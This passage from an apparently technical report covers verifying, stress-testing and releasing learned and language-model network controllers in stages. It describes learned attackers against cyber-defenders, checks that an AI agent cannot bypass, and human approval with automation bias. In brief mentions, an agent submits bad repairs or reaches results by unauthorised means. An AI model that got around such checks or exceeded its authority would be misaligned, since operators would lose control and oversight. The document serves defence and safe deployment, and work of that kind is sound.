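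A stored attack never changes, however, and a collection of stored attacks eventually becomes another fixed attacker. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) shows how much such a collection can miss. The researchers tested two strong defenders from the second CAGE challenge, one of them from the winning team. Neither of the two standard attackers ever disrupted the network's critical server. The researchers then trained new attackers and gave some of them extra abilities, such as flooding a machine with traffic or breaking in with less chance of detection. The best of these disrupted the server in 73% of time steps. Against the winning team's defender, a learned attacker without the extra abilities reached 66%.

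The researchers retrained the other defender against a mix of the new attacker and the two old ones. The new attacker's success rate fell from as much as 71% to between 0 and 8%, depending on its abilities. In a regression test, the old attackers still never succeeded, but the defender's reward against them fell slightly, which the success rate alone would not have shown. For example, the reward fell from −14.9 to −21.2 when the new attacker in training had both extra abilities.

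But Potteiger and colleagues tested the retrained defender against the same attacker it had trained against. They did not train another attacker against it, so their results don't show whether the repair removed the weakness or replaced it with another. An operator should start a new search after each major repair and add whatever it finds to the collection.

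## Proving that a controller stays within limits

A red team stops finding failures either because none are left or because it has run out of ideas. For a small learned controller, a proof can sometimes show which is true. After training, the controller's neural network is a fixed formula made of multiplications, additions and simple switches. A program called a verifier can prove that no input in a stated range makes this formula produce a forbidden output. Such a proof also rules out any hidden trigger in that range that would cause a forbidden output, even one that random tests would miss.

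The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the rule. If it finds one, engineers can replay it like any other failed test. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds throughout the range. Sometimes it runs out of time before doing either, and the result is inconclusive.

### From a sentence to a property

A rule that a verifier can check is called a property. For a controller of sending rates, one useful property is: if queueing delay stays above a threshold, do not increase the sending window (the amount of data that may be on its way at once). Let *d*(*t*) be the delay at step *t*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *W*(*t*) the window and *p* the threshold. Then the property is

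if *d*(*t*−*k*), …, *d*(*t*) all lie in [*p*, 1], then *W*(*t*) − *W*(*t*−1) ≤ 0.

An engineer has to choose the threshold, decide how many steps count as "stays", and state which values of the other measurements the proof should cover. Nobody has to know the best window, as they would for a test with a reference answer.

### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest kind of proof puts whole ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Take one unit with a weight of 2 for delay and −1 for packet loss:

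*y* = 2 × delay − loss.

Suppose delay lies in [0.4, 0.6] and loss in [0, 0.2]. Because loss has a negative weight, the output is lowest when delay is low and loss is high, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.6. It is highest when delay is high and loss is low, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, so the output lies in [0.6, 1.2]. If the limit is 1, the output exceeds it when delay is 0.6 and loss is 0.

Splitting the delay range shows where the output can exceed the limit. For delays in [0.4, 0.5], the highest output is 2 × 0.5 − 0 = 1, so the limit holds whatever the loss, and violations can occur only at delays above 0.5.

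For a whole network, the verifier repeats this calculation layer by layer. Many units also apply max(0, *y*), which replaces negative values with 0, turning the interval [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. The final interval contains every output the network can produce, so a pass is reliable. It may also contain outputs the network can't produce, so a failure may be a false alarm.

For example, suppose two identical units each calculate max(0, *x*) for the same *x* in [−1, 1], and the next unit subtracts one result from the other. The difference is always 0. But the calculation gives each unit the interval [0, 1] without recording that both received the same *x*. It therefore allows one unit to give 0 while the other gives 1, and the difference gets the interval [−1, 1]. The difference would appear able to exceed a limit of 0.5, although no input makes it do so.

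Cutting the range of *x* into 20 pieces of width 0.1 shrinks this error to 0.1, but doing the same for 30 inputs would produce 20³⁰ combinations. Exact verifiers instead treat the two positions of each switch as separate cases. If *x* is negative, both units give 0, and otherwise both give *x*, so the difference is 0 either way. The number of cases can double with each unit, up to about 280 trillion for 48 units. The verifier's speed depends on how many it can rule out without examining them.

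### whiRL and its successor

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) applied whiRL, a tool for proving properties of learned controllers, to three published systems. Aurora sets sending rates, Pensieve picks video quality, and DeepRM chooses which waiting job a computing cluster starts next. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended the tool as whiRL 2.0.

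Both versions can handle rules about several decisions in a row, such as "if conditions stay excellent, the sending rate must eventually rise". The first version uses bounded model checking, which links *k* copies of the neural network. Aurora's input is the last ten sets of measurements, so each later copy's input drops the oldest set from the previous copy's input, keeps the other nine, and adds a new one. The verifier then searches for a violation within *k* steps of a permitted starting point. If it finds none, there may still be one at step *k* + 1.

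The second version adds *k*-induction, which can rule out violations in runs of any length. For the rule about the sending rate, the verifier searches for *k* steps in a row without an increase, starting from any state. If no such sequence exists, no run can go *k* steps without an increase. If one exists, it may start in a state that the controller can never reach, so the result is inconclusive and the tool tries a larger *k*.

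| Controller | Property | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Under excellent conditions, never lower the rate | Violated | not stated |
| Aurora | If excellent conditions last, eventually raise the rate | Proved with *k* = 2 | seconds |
| Aurora | If heavy loss lasts, eventually lower the rate | Proved with *k* = 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | After fast downloads, raise the quality before the video ends | Violated | not stated |
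| Pensieve | After slow downloads, lower the quality before the video ends | Proved under assumptions | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With everything free and small jobs queued, don't wait | Proved | seconds |
| DeepRM | With nothing free and identical jobs queued, wait | Always violated | seconds |

Under excellent conditions, Aurora sometimes lowers its rate, but at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises it. Whether this is acceptable depends on how large the wrong decrease can be, and whiRL 2.0 can find an upper limit on its size within seconds by repeating the search with different limits.

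Amir and colleagues also trained several new copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some copies failed to slow down only when their recent measurements of loss varied widely, and others only when the measurements passed a certain level. A proof for one copy therefore doesn't apply to another, even if their rewards match.

The proof for Pensieve covers less than its one-line description suggests. It assumes that each four-second piece of video took between 4 and 15 seconds to download, and that the last eight pieces all took equally long. In the formal version, the controller passes as long as it ranks some other quality above the highest one, so it could choose the second-highest on a very slow connection and still pass.

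DeepRM's violation turned out to be a bias. When all five places in its queue hold identical jobs, DeepRM always rates "start job 2" above "wait", even if every processor is busy. The proof of this showed that the counterexamples from the first version of whiRL, which had looked like isolated failures, were the controller's normal behaviour. The proof compares job 2 only with waiting, not with the other four jobs, but it covers every level of resource use, which no number of tests could do.

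### Putting the verifier into training

Finding a violation doesn't repair the controller, and a newly trained controller may also fail. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) therefore made the verifier part of the training in *C3*. They later renamed the method *Canopy*, the name of the controller that lost the least bandwidth in Chen and colleagues' attacks. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

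C3 starts from Orca, which corrects the window that Cubic proposes:

window = 2^(2*a*) × Cubic's window, with *a* between −1 and 1.

Orca can therefore multiply the window by anything from 1/4 to 4. If Cubic proposes 100 packets, Orca can set between 25 and 400. The formula itself guarantees these limits, but Orca can still make serious mistakes within them. In one test with low delays, Cubic proposed a window of more than 100 and Orca kept cutting it to less than 50. In another, the researchers randomly altered the delay measurement by up to 5%, as ordinary measurement errors can, and Orca kept its window small when it should have enlarged it. Across all their tests, this noise cut Orca's use of the available bandwidth by up to 18%.

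During training, C3 calculates a certificate at each step:

1. It takes the range of delays in the property, such as [0.75, 1], and divides it into five parts.
2. It uses interval propagation to find the range of possible window changes for each part.
3. It scores each part by the share of that range that the property permits. If the window might change by anything from −3 to +1 packets and the property forbids increases, the score is 3/4.
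4. It trains the controller on 0.75 × Orca's usual reward + 0.25 × the certificate score.

A plain pass or fail would have given most early versions of the controller a zero, leaving them nothing to learn from. The certificate score also revealed a problem with Orca's ordinary training, in which Orca earned more reward by following the property less, so the score fell as the reward rose.

Yang and colleagues compared the controllers on 22 recordings of changing bandwidth, 18 of them artificial. C3's 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29–78% lower on links with large ones. C3 used up to 5% more of the bandwidth on links with small buffers, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers, where it waited for the queue to drain before speeding up. A second version, trained to ignore small measurement errors, lost at most 2% of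 its utilisation under the 5% noise.

Even with these gains, the certificate held in full for only 50–71% of decisions, depending on the type of link and whether delays were high or low. That is about two to six times Orca's share. Some of the failures may be false alarms, since interval propagation is imprecise. Each certificate covers a range of delays but fixes throughput, loss and the other inputs at the values measured at that moment. Training with the verifier ran at about a fifth of the usual speed.

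### Comparing two decisions of one controller

Many earlier proofs covered one situation at a time, such as an almost empty video buffer and a particular low speed. The engineer had to pick the situations and know which answers would be wrong. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid this by comparing two decisions of the same controller. Let *x* be any input in the range, *s* a small change to it and π the policy. A symbolic property then requires that

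for every *x* and every permitted *s*, *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *limit*.

If *f* is the absolute difference, the property limits how strongly the controller reacts to noise. If *f* is a difference in one direction, the property can require that a faster connection never leads to much lower video quality.

The tool diffRL makes two linked copies of the neural network and a separate query for each pair of actions that would violate the property. Pensieve has six quality levels, so six pairs represent a drop of three levels or more. diffRL can send each query to three verifiers. One works through the cases, one solves equations with a yes-or-no variable for each switch, and one combines bounds with splitting. Each verifier has ten minutes per query.

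Using several verifiers made a large difference. Two of the three support Pensieve's design, and for a Pensieve network with 103,174 parameters, about 60% of the settled queries were settled by only one of them while the other timed out. A smaller version, with 27,142 parameters, earned nearly the same reward during training and left about 45% fewer queries unsettled, so an operator who expects to need a proof should try a smaller network first. Some queries that were safe at one point in training became unsafe later.

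For Aurora, the verifiers proved all three properties over the middle 70% of each input's range. Over the full ranges, one verifier found violations of all three properties, and the other two ran out of time. Because this version of Aurora has nine inputs, the proofs cover only 0.7⁹, or about 4%, of all input combinations, and they leave out the extremes that a storm or an attack might produce.

The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, a learned controller that divides radio capacity between slices. In a version with only 30 possible allocation levels, a change of 0.001 in inputs scaled from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29 when the network was nearly idle. An attacker who can slightly alter one cell's reports could exploit such a jump, although the proof doesn't show how often the network is in that state.

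### How a property can express a bias

A paired test covers a few hundred pairs of inputs, while a symbolic property can cover every pair in a range. Suppose a controller receives the type of each cell, with 0 for urban and 1 for rural. The verifier changes only that input and keeps demand, signal and everything else equal. The property is

π(urban, rest) − π(rural, rest) ≤ 2 blocks, for every value of the rest.

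A hypothetical controller gives each cell 100 × load − 5 × type blocks, so rural cells always get five too few. For loads between 0.4 and 0.6, urban cells get 40 to 60 blocks and rural cells get 35 to 55. Subtracting these intervals gives a difference between −15 and 25, which is too wide to show whether the property holds. As with the two identical units, the subtraction ignores that both cells have the same load. An exact verifier accounts for this and finds a difference of 5 at every load.

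Most controllers don't receive a label such as "rural", so they would automatically satisfy a property about that label. For example, the satellite scheduler in Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues' simulation favoured cities through signal quality alone. In such cases, the property should be about the input that stands in for the group. Zangooei and colleagues tested a suitable property on CMARS, requiring that the controller not take away many of a slice's resource blocks when the slice's signal gets worse. They found counterexamples, which they describe as rare but realistic situations that the training data seemed to under-represent.

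Their test counted only losses of at least 8 units in the 15-level version and 16 in the 30-level version. A controller that took 7 units from every slice with a weak signal would have passed. An operator looking for bias needs a much smaller tolerance, which creates more forbidden pairs and more queries. The answer also describes the worst case, not the average, so it can't replace measuring how much service each group receives.

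### Checking each action

An operator can also check each action before it takes effect, without proving anything about the policy. In *Certified Closed-Loop Control for Packet Networks*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) place a small program between the agent and the network. The agent proposes how much capacity each queue should get, and the program applies the closest allocation that satisfies a list of limits. The guarantee covers only the allocation the program applies, so it holds whether the proposal comes from a neural network, a language model or an attacker.

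One kind of limit is a service floor. In the earlier attack with extra requests, the ambulance slice got only 20 of the 100 blocks and needed 40. With a floor of 40% for the ambulances, the closest permitted division is 60 and 40, so the attack no longer harms them. Another limit caps the length of a queue:

data removed ≥ data waiting + most that could arrive − cap.

If 30 packets are waiting, at most 20 more can arrive and the queue's cap is 40, the program must remove at least 10 to guarantee that the queue stays within the cap. But removed packets include dropped ones, so a short queue doesn't prove good service. To prove good service, the operator also needs the floor.

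The guarantee holds only if arrivals stay below the declared maximum, the estimate of how much data is waiting is not too low, and the equipment delivers at least an agreed share of the service it was told to give. If the limits cannot be met, for example because of overload, the program reports this and chooses the action that comes closest to meeting them.

In simulation, the check changed little when the agent's proposals were sensible. When the agent deliberately starved some queues, the check greatly reduced the longest delays and restored throughput. It took an average of 37 microseconds for 128 queues and 335 microseconds for 512, within a control step of one millisecond. These times exclude the agent's calculation and the reading of telemetry. Bilal and colleagues tested the method only in a Python simulator, so it is unclear how closely real schedulers would follow its instructions.

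### When a proof is true but not enough

A controller can satisfy a property and still perform badly. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a controller satisfies both their noise and direction properties if it always takes the same action. A reasonable property can also be wrong for some networks. On a link shared with a sender that keeps the queue full, delay stays high whatever the controller does, so a rule against increasing the window at high delay would stop the controller from ever getting a fair share of the bandwidth.

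Proofs about long runs also need a model of the network, which may be incomplete. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) describes this as the main obstacle for an operator who wants to verify a new sending-rate controller, and adds that the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of steps. Properties of a single decision mostly avoid this problem because they cover every input in the range, however the network produced it. But a series of individually acceptable decisions can lead to a bad result.

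Language models are far too large for these tools. Even a small one with 7 billion parameters is about 68,000 times as large as the bigger Pensieve network, on which many queries already went unresolved. Language models also take text as input, which has no natural equivalent of a range such as "delay between 0.4 and 0.6". The operator can still prove properties of the configuration that the model writes.

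### Verifying what a language model proposes

Suppose an access list blocks a branch office from reaching the payments database. A language-model agent adds a backup link to the office but doesn't apply the list to it. While the main link works, traffic takes that route and every test passes. When the main link fails, the office can reach the database.

A configuration verifier can find this before anything fails. It turns the routers' configurations into a set of equations in which each link may be up or down and other networks may announce any route. It then searches for a combination of link states and announcements that breaks a requirement, here that the office must never reach the database. In a network with 50 links, an emulator would have to run each of the 1,275 ways that one or two links can fail, while the verifier covers them all in one search.

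Besides Batfish, the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes Minesweeper, which checks a wider set of properties, and VeriFlow, which sits between the controller and the devices and blocks unsafe forwarding rules before they take effect.

The check protects the network only if the agent can't bypass it. In Asadli and colleagues' experiments, agents that could consult a verifier still broke some working services, because they were free to submit bad repairs. For a firm guarantee, a separate program should install exactly the version that passed, and the agent should have no other way to change the routers. If the network is already faulty, the program can reject any change that would break something that still works.

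The proof is also only as good as the verifier's model of the routers, which experts write by hand. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which operators' most common reason for not using verifiers was that the tools didn't support their protocols and features. Manufacturers' software departs from the published standards and behaves differently between releases.

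The researchers tried to automate this work. A coding agent extends the verifier's model, and a program compares the result with the routes that emulated routers or an established simulator calculate for the same network. The model has to accept those routes and reject all others. Each disagreement goes back to the coding agent, while a second agent writes new tests to find more errors. They used two Claude models to add three missing features to a small verifier, at a cost of $19 to $42 per run. Every final version passed all of its 544 to 648 tests. With a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, the process failed on all three features.

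For one feature, the coding agents first followed the order of steps in the published standard, then changed it when tests showed that the routing software used a different order. But the reference for that feature and one other was Batfish, so any mistakes in Batfish may also be in the new model. In most runs, new tests also found errors in a model that had passed all the earlier tests. Protogeros and colleagues therefore don't claim that the result is proved correct, though they note that hand-written models aren't proved correct either.

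Two models that pass the same tests can also differ greatly in speed. On a network of 18 routers, one took 0.16 seconds to prove that traffic would survive any single link failure, while another had not finished after 20 minutes. An operator who wants to check every change before it goes live should measure proof times on a network of realistic size.

Even with an accurate model, someone has to choose the requirements. *Aether* (2026) gives this job to agents, which read a description of the planned change and put together checks for it. This could catch problems that a fixed list leaves out. But if the agents misread the description in the same way as the agent that wrote the change, a wrong configuration will pass. The most important prohibitions, such as the one on reaching the payments database, should come from a list that no agent can edit.

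## Testing agents together and releasing them in stages

Most of the checks described so far examine one agent while the rest of the network follows a script. A live network may run several agents at once, often from different suppliers, and agents that each pass their own tests can still fail when they run together.

### Two sensible decisions that clash

Suppose three neighbouring cells can each serve 100 phones well. Cell A has 95 phones, B has 10 and C has 85. An energy-saving agent may switch off any cell with fewer than 15 phones if its neighbours have room for them. It may therefore switch off B, because A and C have 20 free places between them. A load-balancing agent moves phones out of any cell with more than 90, so it starts moving 40 phones from A to B.

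Either action would be fine alone, but both agents read the same figures and act within a second or two of each other. Cell B shuts down with 50 phones on it or on their way to it, and all 50 have to find another cell at the same time. A and C end up with about 95 phones each, so the energy-saving agent switches B back on. B is empty at first, so if the agent checks before any phones arrive, it will switch B off again.

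*PACIFISTA*, a framework for managing conflicts in Open RAN by Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), gives this kind of clash as an example of what operators can't tolerate. *Large-scale wireless network management via Open-RAN Tandem Apps* (2026) describes a design that prevents it by fixing the order of events. Before a cell switches off, the network notifies the xApp that steers traffic, which moves the remaining phones to other cells. The cell switches off only when it is empty, and then neither it nor its neighbours may switch on or off for a fixed period. A long period prevents repeated switching but delays the response to a sudden crowd. Both applications must also follow the same procedure, which an operator can't assume when they come from different suppliers.

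### Direct and indirect conflicts

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the specifications for Open RAN, classifies conflicts between applications by what the applications control. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter, as when one lowers a cell's transmit power to save energy while another raises it to improve coverage. In an indirect conflict, they set different parameters that affect each other or the same performance measure. The clash over cell B is indirect because one agent controls whether the cell is on and the other controls which phones use it. If nobody can observe the link between the parameters, the Alliance calls the conflict implicit.

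A program can find direct conflicts by comparing the agents' commands. To find indirect ones, it also needs a map of which settings affect which measurements. Some of these effects are easy to predict. For example, Qazzaz, Salama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Joint Optimisation of Load Balancing and Energy Efficiency for O-RAN Deployments* that switching cells off leaves the load uneven, so the phones that have to move may get fewer resource blocks. Finding implicit conflicts usually means running the agents together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

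### Two experiments with conflicting xApps

Brach del Prever and colleagues measured conflicts between xApps on Colosseum, a radio network emulator, with one base station, six phones and 50 resource blocks. An xApp that maximised throughput delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s to the broadband slice when it ran alone. An energy-saving xApp gave that slice only about five blocks. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput was about half what the first xApp delivered alone, and the slice used more blocks than under the energy-saving xApp alone, so neither xApp achieved its goal.

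In another comparison, adding a second xApp with a similar policy cut broadband throughput by 16%, and adding one with a very different policy cut it by 32%. Every 250 milliseconds, each of these artificial xApps drew a new random division of the blocks around its own fixed average. The losses therefore show what happens when two programs keep overwriting each other's allocations, but not how two learned controllers would react to each other.

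PACIFISTA is meant to predict such losses before release. It runs each application alone under set conditions and records the distributions of its settings and the resulting performance. It then scores the difference between two applications' distributions from 0 to 1, and the operator sets the highest acceptable score. With a limit of 0.25, the similar pair (0.21) could run together, but the dissimilar pair (0.59) could not. The permitted pair still reduced broadband users' throughput by 16%, so the limit does not cap the harm a permitted pair can do. The effect also differed between slices, as the xApp with the similar policy gave the delay-sensitive slice 51% more blocks and shortened its queue by 84%.

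Testing ten agents separately takes ten runs, instead of the 45 needed to test every pair, but separate runs can't capture the timing of the clash over cell B. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave the effect of such timing to future work. An operator can use the scores to decide which pairs to run together first.

In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) tested xApps together using a real radio and five ordinary smartphones. One xApp adjusted how much of the cell each of three slices received, up to 39% per slice. Another guaranteed 40% of the cell to one phone in each slice. In 17 minutes, a detector logged 147 cases in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's share and 49 in which the guarantees together exceeded the whole cell. The settings made both kinds of conflict certain, because each 40% guarantee was above the 39%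 maximum and the three guarantees totaled 120%. The counts therefore show that the detector works, but they don't indicate how often conflicts arise in normal operation. Sinha and colleagues did not measure the effect on the phones.

The same study also found that slices exceeded their supposed maximum in 13% of measurements in a short run and 39% in a longer one, apparently because the base station treated the maximum as a weight rather than a hard limit. An operator who relies on such a limit to stop two agents from interfering with each other should first test it on their own equipment. The base station also rejected 11 of the 207 commands for individual phones because the phones had reconnected under new identifiers.

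### Recording the assumptions behind a decision

A decision can become wrong between the moment an agent makes it and the moment it takes effect. Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose recording each decision as

*d* = (action, assumptions, dependencies).

The decision is valid at time *t* only if its assumptions about the network still hold and its dependencies (the resources, rules and other agents it relies on) have not changed too much. For cell B, the action is to switch the cell off, and the assumptions are that B has fewer than 15 phones, that A and C have room for them, and that no other agent is moving phones to B. The load-balancing agent's command breaks the last assumption, so the decision is no longer valid, even though the energy-saving agent made no mistake.

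A separate program between the agents and the network would check each action before it was carried out. The program could accept, modify, delay or reject the action, or reverse one that had already taken effect. In Belter and Głąbowski's example, an energy-saving controller tries to switch off a radio carrier, and another controller then predicts more traffic. The program lowers the carrier's power instead, because the operator has ranked continuous service above saving energy.

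A neural network doesn't provide a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski would assemble one from the operator's rules, a snapshot of conditions when the decision was made, explanation tools and a record of earlier results. If the list is incomplete, the program can treat the decision as valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same. Conditions on a busy network change constantly, so this cautious rule might block many good decisions.

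The check also has to be fast enough:

time to decide + time to check + time to carry out ≤ time available.

If an xApp has a 100-millisecond deadline and needs 60 milliseconds to decide and 25 to act, 15 remain for the check. The proposed design has not been tested in experiments, so it is unclear whether it can meet such deadlines, how many conflicts it would prevent and how many good actions it would block.

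Agents may also depend on tools from other suppliers. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026), a proposal from Ericsson, describes a tool that recommends antenna settings and starts giving bad advice after a faulty update. Its supplier notices and restricts the tool in its own systems, but another supplier's agent keeps following the advice because it receives no warning. The proposal adds a shared trust status to the standard interfaces for managing mobile networks. Every agent that uses the tool would receive a notice when the status changes, and operators could trace which earlier changes the tool had influenced. Sharma and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation, and it depends on suppliers promptly reporting their own faults.

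### Four stages of release

Even careful joint tests will miss some conflicts, so operators should give a new agent control in stages. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends tying each increase in an agent's authority to checks the agent can't bypass, including staged release and a way to undo its changes. The survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. Operators who want an agent to make changes will therefore have to collect much of the evidence themselves.

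The minimum lengths below are rules of thumb based on traffic cycles and the arithmetic of rare events, not an industry standard.

| Stage | Can reveal | Can miss | Minimum length | Withdraw the agent if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Overload, broken prohibitions and conflicts in the situations the twin models | Anything the twin leaves out or models wrongly | All recorded past outages, plus enough varied scenarios to support the claimed failure rate | It breaks a prohibition, or the twin stops matching the network |
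| Shadow mode | Missing or unusual data, late decisions, skewed proposals, clashing commands | The effects of the agent's own actions | Two full weeks | Its proposals break a limit, arrive too late or repeatedly disadvantage one group |
| Canary release | Real effects on users and other agents in a small area | Rare faults and effects that need a larger area | 3,000 clean cell-days to claim less than one failure per 1,000 | Any group's service falls below a limit set in advance, or an attempt to undo a change fails |
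| Wider release | Effects that grow with the area covered | Conditions that haven't occurred yet | One full week for each enlargement | As for the canary, or if service worsens in areas still using the old controller |

A cell-day is one cell running for one day, so 100 cells reach 3,000 cell-days in a month. Cells in the same town share weather, events and equipment, so they aren't independent trials. Rare conditions take longer to observe. If a certain kind of congestion occurs at random about once a month, a one-month stage has a 63% chance of including it, and a three-month stage has a 95% chance. An operator who can't wait that long should at least reproduce the condition in the twin.

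### What a digital twin can show

A twin lets an operator try actions that would be too risky on customers, such as switching off half the cells in a district. It can also show the drawbacks that come with an agent's benefits. *ONDT* (2026) describes a test of an energy-saving rApp in a virtual Open RAN. The rApp cut energy use by about 35%, but throughput outages, in which phones get less than their required data rate, rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. Some people could be affected much more than this average. If the whole increase fell on the tenth of phones nearest the switched-off cells, their outage rate would rise by 30 to 40 percentage points. An operator can use the twin to measure the increase in each area before any customer is affected.

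Like a simulator built from old logs, a digital twin may poorly predict the effects of a new agent. Sinha and colleagues ran their slicing xApp in simulation before trying it on hardware. In simulation, the load crossed the xApp's thresholds smoothly, but with real phones it jumped by tens of percentage points between consecutive measurements.

A twin that was accurate at first can also drift from the live network. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, studied two xApps that request different transmit powers for the same cell. A twin predicts the result of each possible compromise, and a program normally applies the one predicted to work best. The program also keeps a running average of the twin's prediction errors, weighting recent errors more heavily. If this average passes a threshold, the program stops using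 the twin and returns to the setting that has worked best so far on the live network.

In simulation, the researchers gave the twin an error of 10 decibels, a factor of ten in power. Regret, the benefit lost compared with the best possible choice, was 11.19 when the program always relied on the twin and 0.55 when it checked the twin's errors. The method needs a warm-up period and a best setting that stays roughly the same over time. After a sudden change in the network, the last good setting may be wrong too.

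### Why shadow mode can't show the agent's effects

Shadow mode, which logs the agent's decisions without carrying them out, exposes problems that a twin may not contain, such as late measurements, mislabelled cells and phones that change identifiers. An analyst can also compare the agent's proposals with the old controller's actions for each group of users. If the agent would regularly give rural cells fewer blocks than they need, the analyst will see this in the log before anyone loses service. Sinha and colleagues' detector reads only commands, so a similar program could look for direct conflicts among the proposals of several agents in shadow mode.

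But the old controller still runs the network, so each new observation results from the controller's last action, not the agent's. Suppose the agent proposes to switch off cell B, and the old controller leaves it on. The ten phones in B keep their good service and the log shows no problem, but we can't tell from it whether A and C would have served those phones as well as B did.

Shadow mode can also make a good agent look bad. Suppose the agent proposes 60 blocks for a slice with a long queue, but the old controller grants only 40. The queue keeps growing, so the agent proposes 70 and then 80. With 60 blocks the queue might have cleared, and the agent would then have proposed fewer. It is more dangerous when shadow mode hides a real fault. An agent that overcorrects can look steady because it never has to react to the results.

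### Why a trial on part of the traffic misleads

A canary release shows a new agent's real effects. An A/B test during the release gives the new agent a random 5% of connections and compares them with the other 95%. On a shared network, this comparison can give the wrong answer because both groups compete for the same links.

In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), Spang, Hannan and colleagues demonstrated the problem with ten applications on one link, each using one or two connections. The usual internet protocol divides a link about equally among connections, so an application with two gets twice as much as one with a single connection. The figures below come from dividing a 10 Gbit/s link equally among the connections.

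| Applications using two connections | Each of them gets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 Gbit/s |
| 1 | 1.82 Gbit/s | 0.91 Gbit/s |
| 5 | 1.33 Gbit/s | 0.67 Gbit/s |
| 9 | 1.05 Gbit/s | 0.53 Gbit/s |
| 10 | 1.00 Gbit/s | – |

However the applications were split between one connection and two, an A/B test would show that a second connection doubles throughput. In the experiment, applications with two connections did get twice the throughput of those with one. But when all ten applications used two, each got exactly the same throughput as when all ten used one, and they had to resend more lost data.

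An A/B test measures

new group's average − old group's average, during the trial,

while the operator needs to know

average if everyone has the new agent − average if everyone has the old one.

With one application in the new group, the first difference is 1.82 − 0.91 = 0.91 Gbit/s, while the second is 1.00 − 1.00 = 0. The trial also lowers the old group's average from 1.00 to 0.91 Gbit/s.

The error can also change direction. Spang and colleagues compared two widely used methods of controlling sending rates that perform identically when all traffic uses the same one. In A/B tests, the method being tested appeared to deliver 150% more throughput when a few connections used it and 75% less when most did, so an operator could adopt or reject it depending only on the size of the trial.

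The researchers, some of whom worked at Netflix, had encountered this problem in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, streaming services limited video quality to relieve the internet, and congestion fell in some networks. But when the team limited only part of the traffic on a very congested network, the limited traffic had 5% lower throughput and 5% higher delay than the rest. Both groups used the same links, so the unlimited traffic could use any capacity the limited traffic freed. The team then ran different experiments on two congested links with similar traffic and confirmed that the limit reduced congestion.

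Few operators have two such links, so Spang and colleagues suggest two alternatives. The first is to enlarge the trial in steps and check whether the old group's service changes as the new group grows. In the example above, the old group's average falls from 0.91 to 0.53 Gbit/s, which reveals the interference. The second is a switchback experiment, which moves all the traffic in one place back and forth between the new and old controllers and compares the periods. In simulations based on the two-link data, both methods greatly reduced the error.

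In a mobile network, the operator can assign whole groups of neighbouring cells to the new agent, because phones in one cell compete for the same radio resource blocks. The operator should also measure the cells just outside the group, because a load-balancing agent can make its own cells look better by pushing phones into neighbouring ones. In a switchback experiment, each controller should run on a similar mix of weekdays and weekends, and the analyst should leave out the first minutes after each switch, when the previous controller's effects may persist.

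The operator should practise withdrawing the agent while it controls only a few cells. Some actions, such as moving a service to another data centre, are not simple to undo. Belter and Głąbowski suggest recording the current state before each action, along with the steps that would reverse the action or compensate for it.

### When a person has to approve

Some actions are too risky to leave to an agent even after a canary release reveals no problems. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company keeps human approval for critical changes, although its RAN Guardian already adjusts individual mobile sites by itself. TM Forum similarly distinguishes restarting a minor application from changing the routing of a national network. It also argues that operators should treat a good result as a failure if the agent achieved it by unauthorised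 means.

Reviewing 1,000 proposals a day at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. A reviewer who has to hurry, or who has seen hundreds of good proposals in a row, may start approving them without checking. Researchers who study pilots and doctors call this over-reliance "automation bias." There is little direct evidence on how often it happens with network agents.

An operator can measure how often reviewers approve wrong proposals by mixing planted errors with the real proposals and having the approval system discard them after review. Suppose reviewers approve 15 of 60 planted errors, or 25% (95% confidence interval about 16% to 37%). At that rate, if the agent makes 200 proposals a day and 2% are wrong, reviewers will approve about one wrong change a day. The planted errors should resemble the agent's own plausible mistakes, since obvious ones would make the reviewers seem better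 than they are. The operator should also count how many correct proposals the reviewers reject.

A reviewer can't judge a change from the agent's summary alone, because the summary may repeat the agent's mistake. The reviewer needs to see:

- the exact change, and which cells and customers it affects
- the original measurements and logs, with text from outsiders marked
- the assumptions behind the change, and what other agents are about to do
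- the results from the verifier and the digital twin
- how to undo the change, and how long that would take.

For the most serious changes, the reviewer can write down a diagnosis before seeing the agent's. This takes longer, but it keeps the agent's explanation from influencing the reviewer's diagnosis. The system also needs a safe default for when no reviewer responds, usually to leave the network as it is.

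### What the EU's AI Act requires

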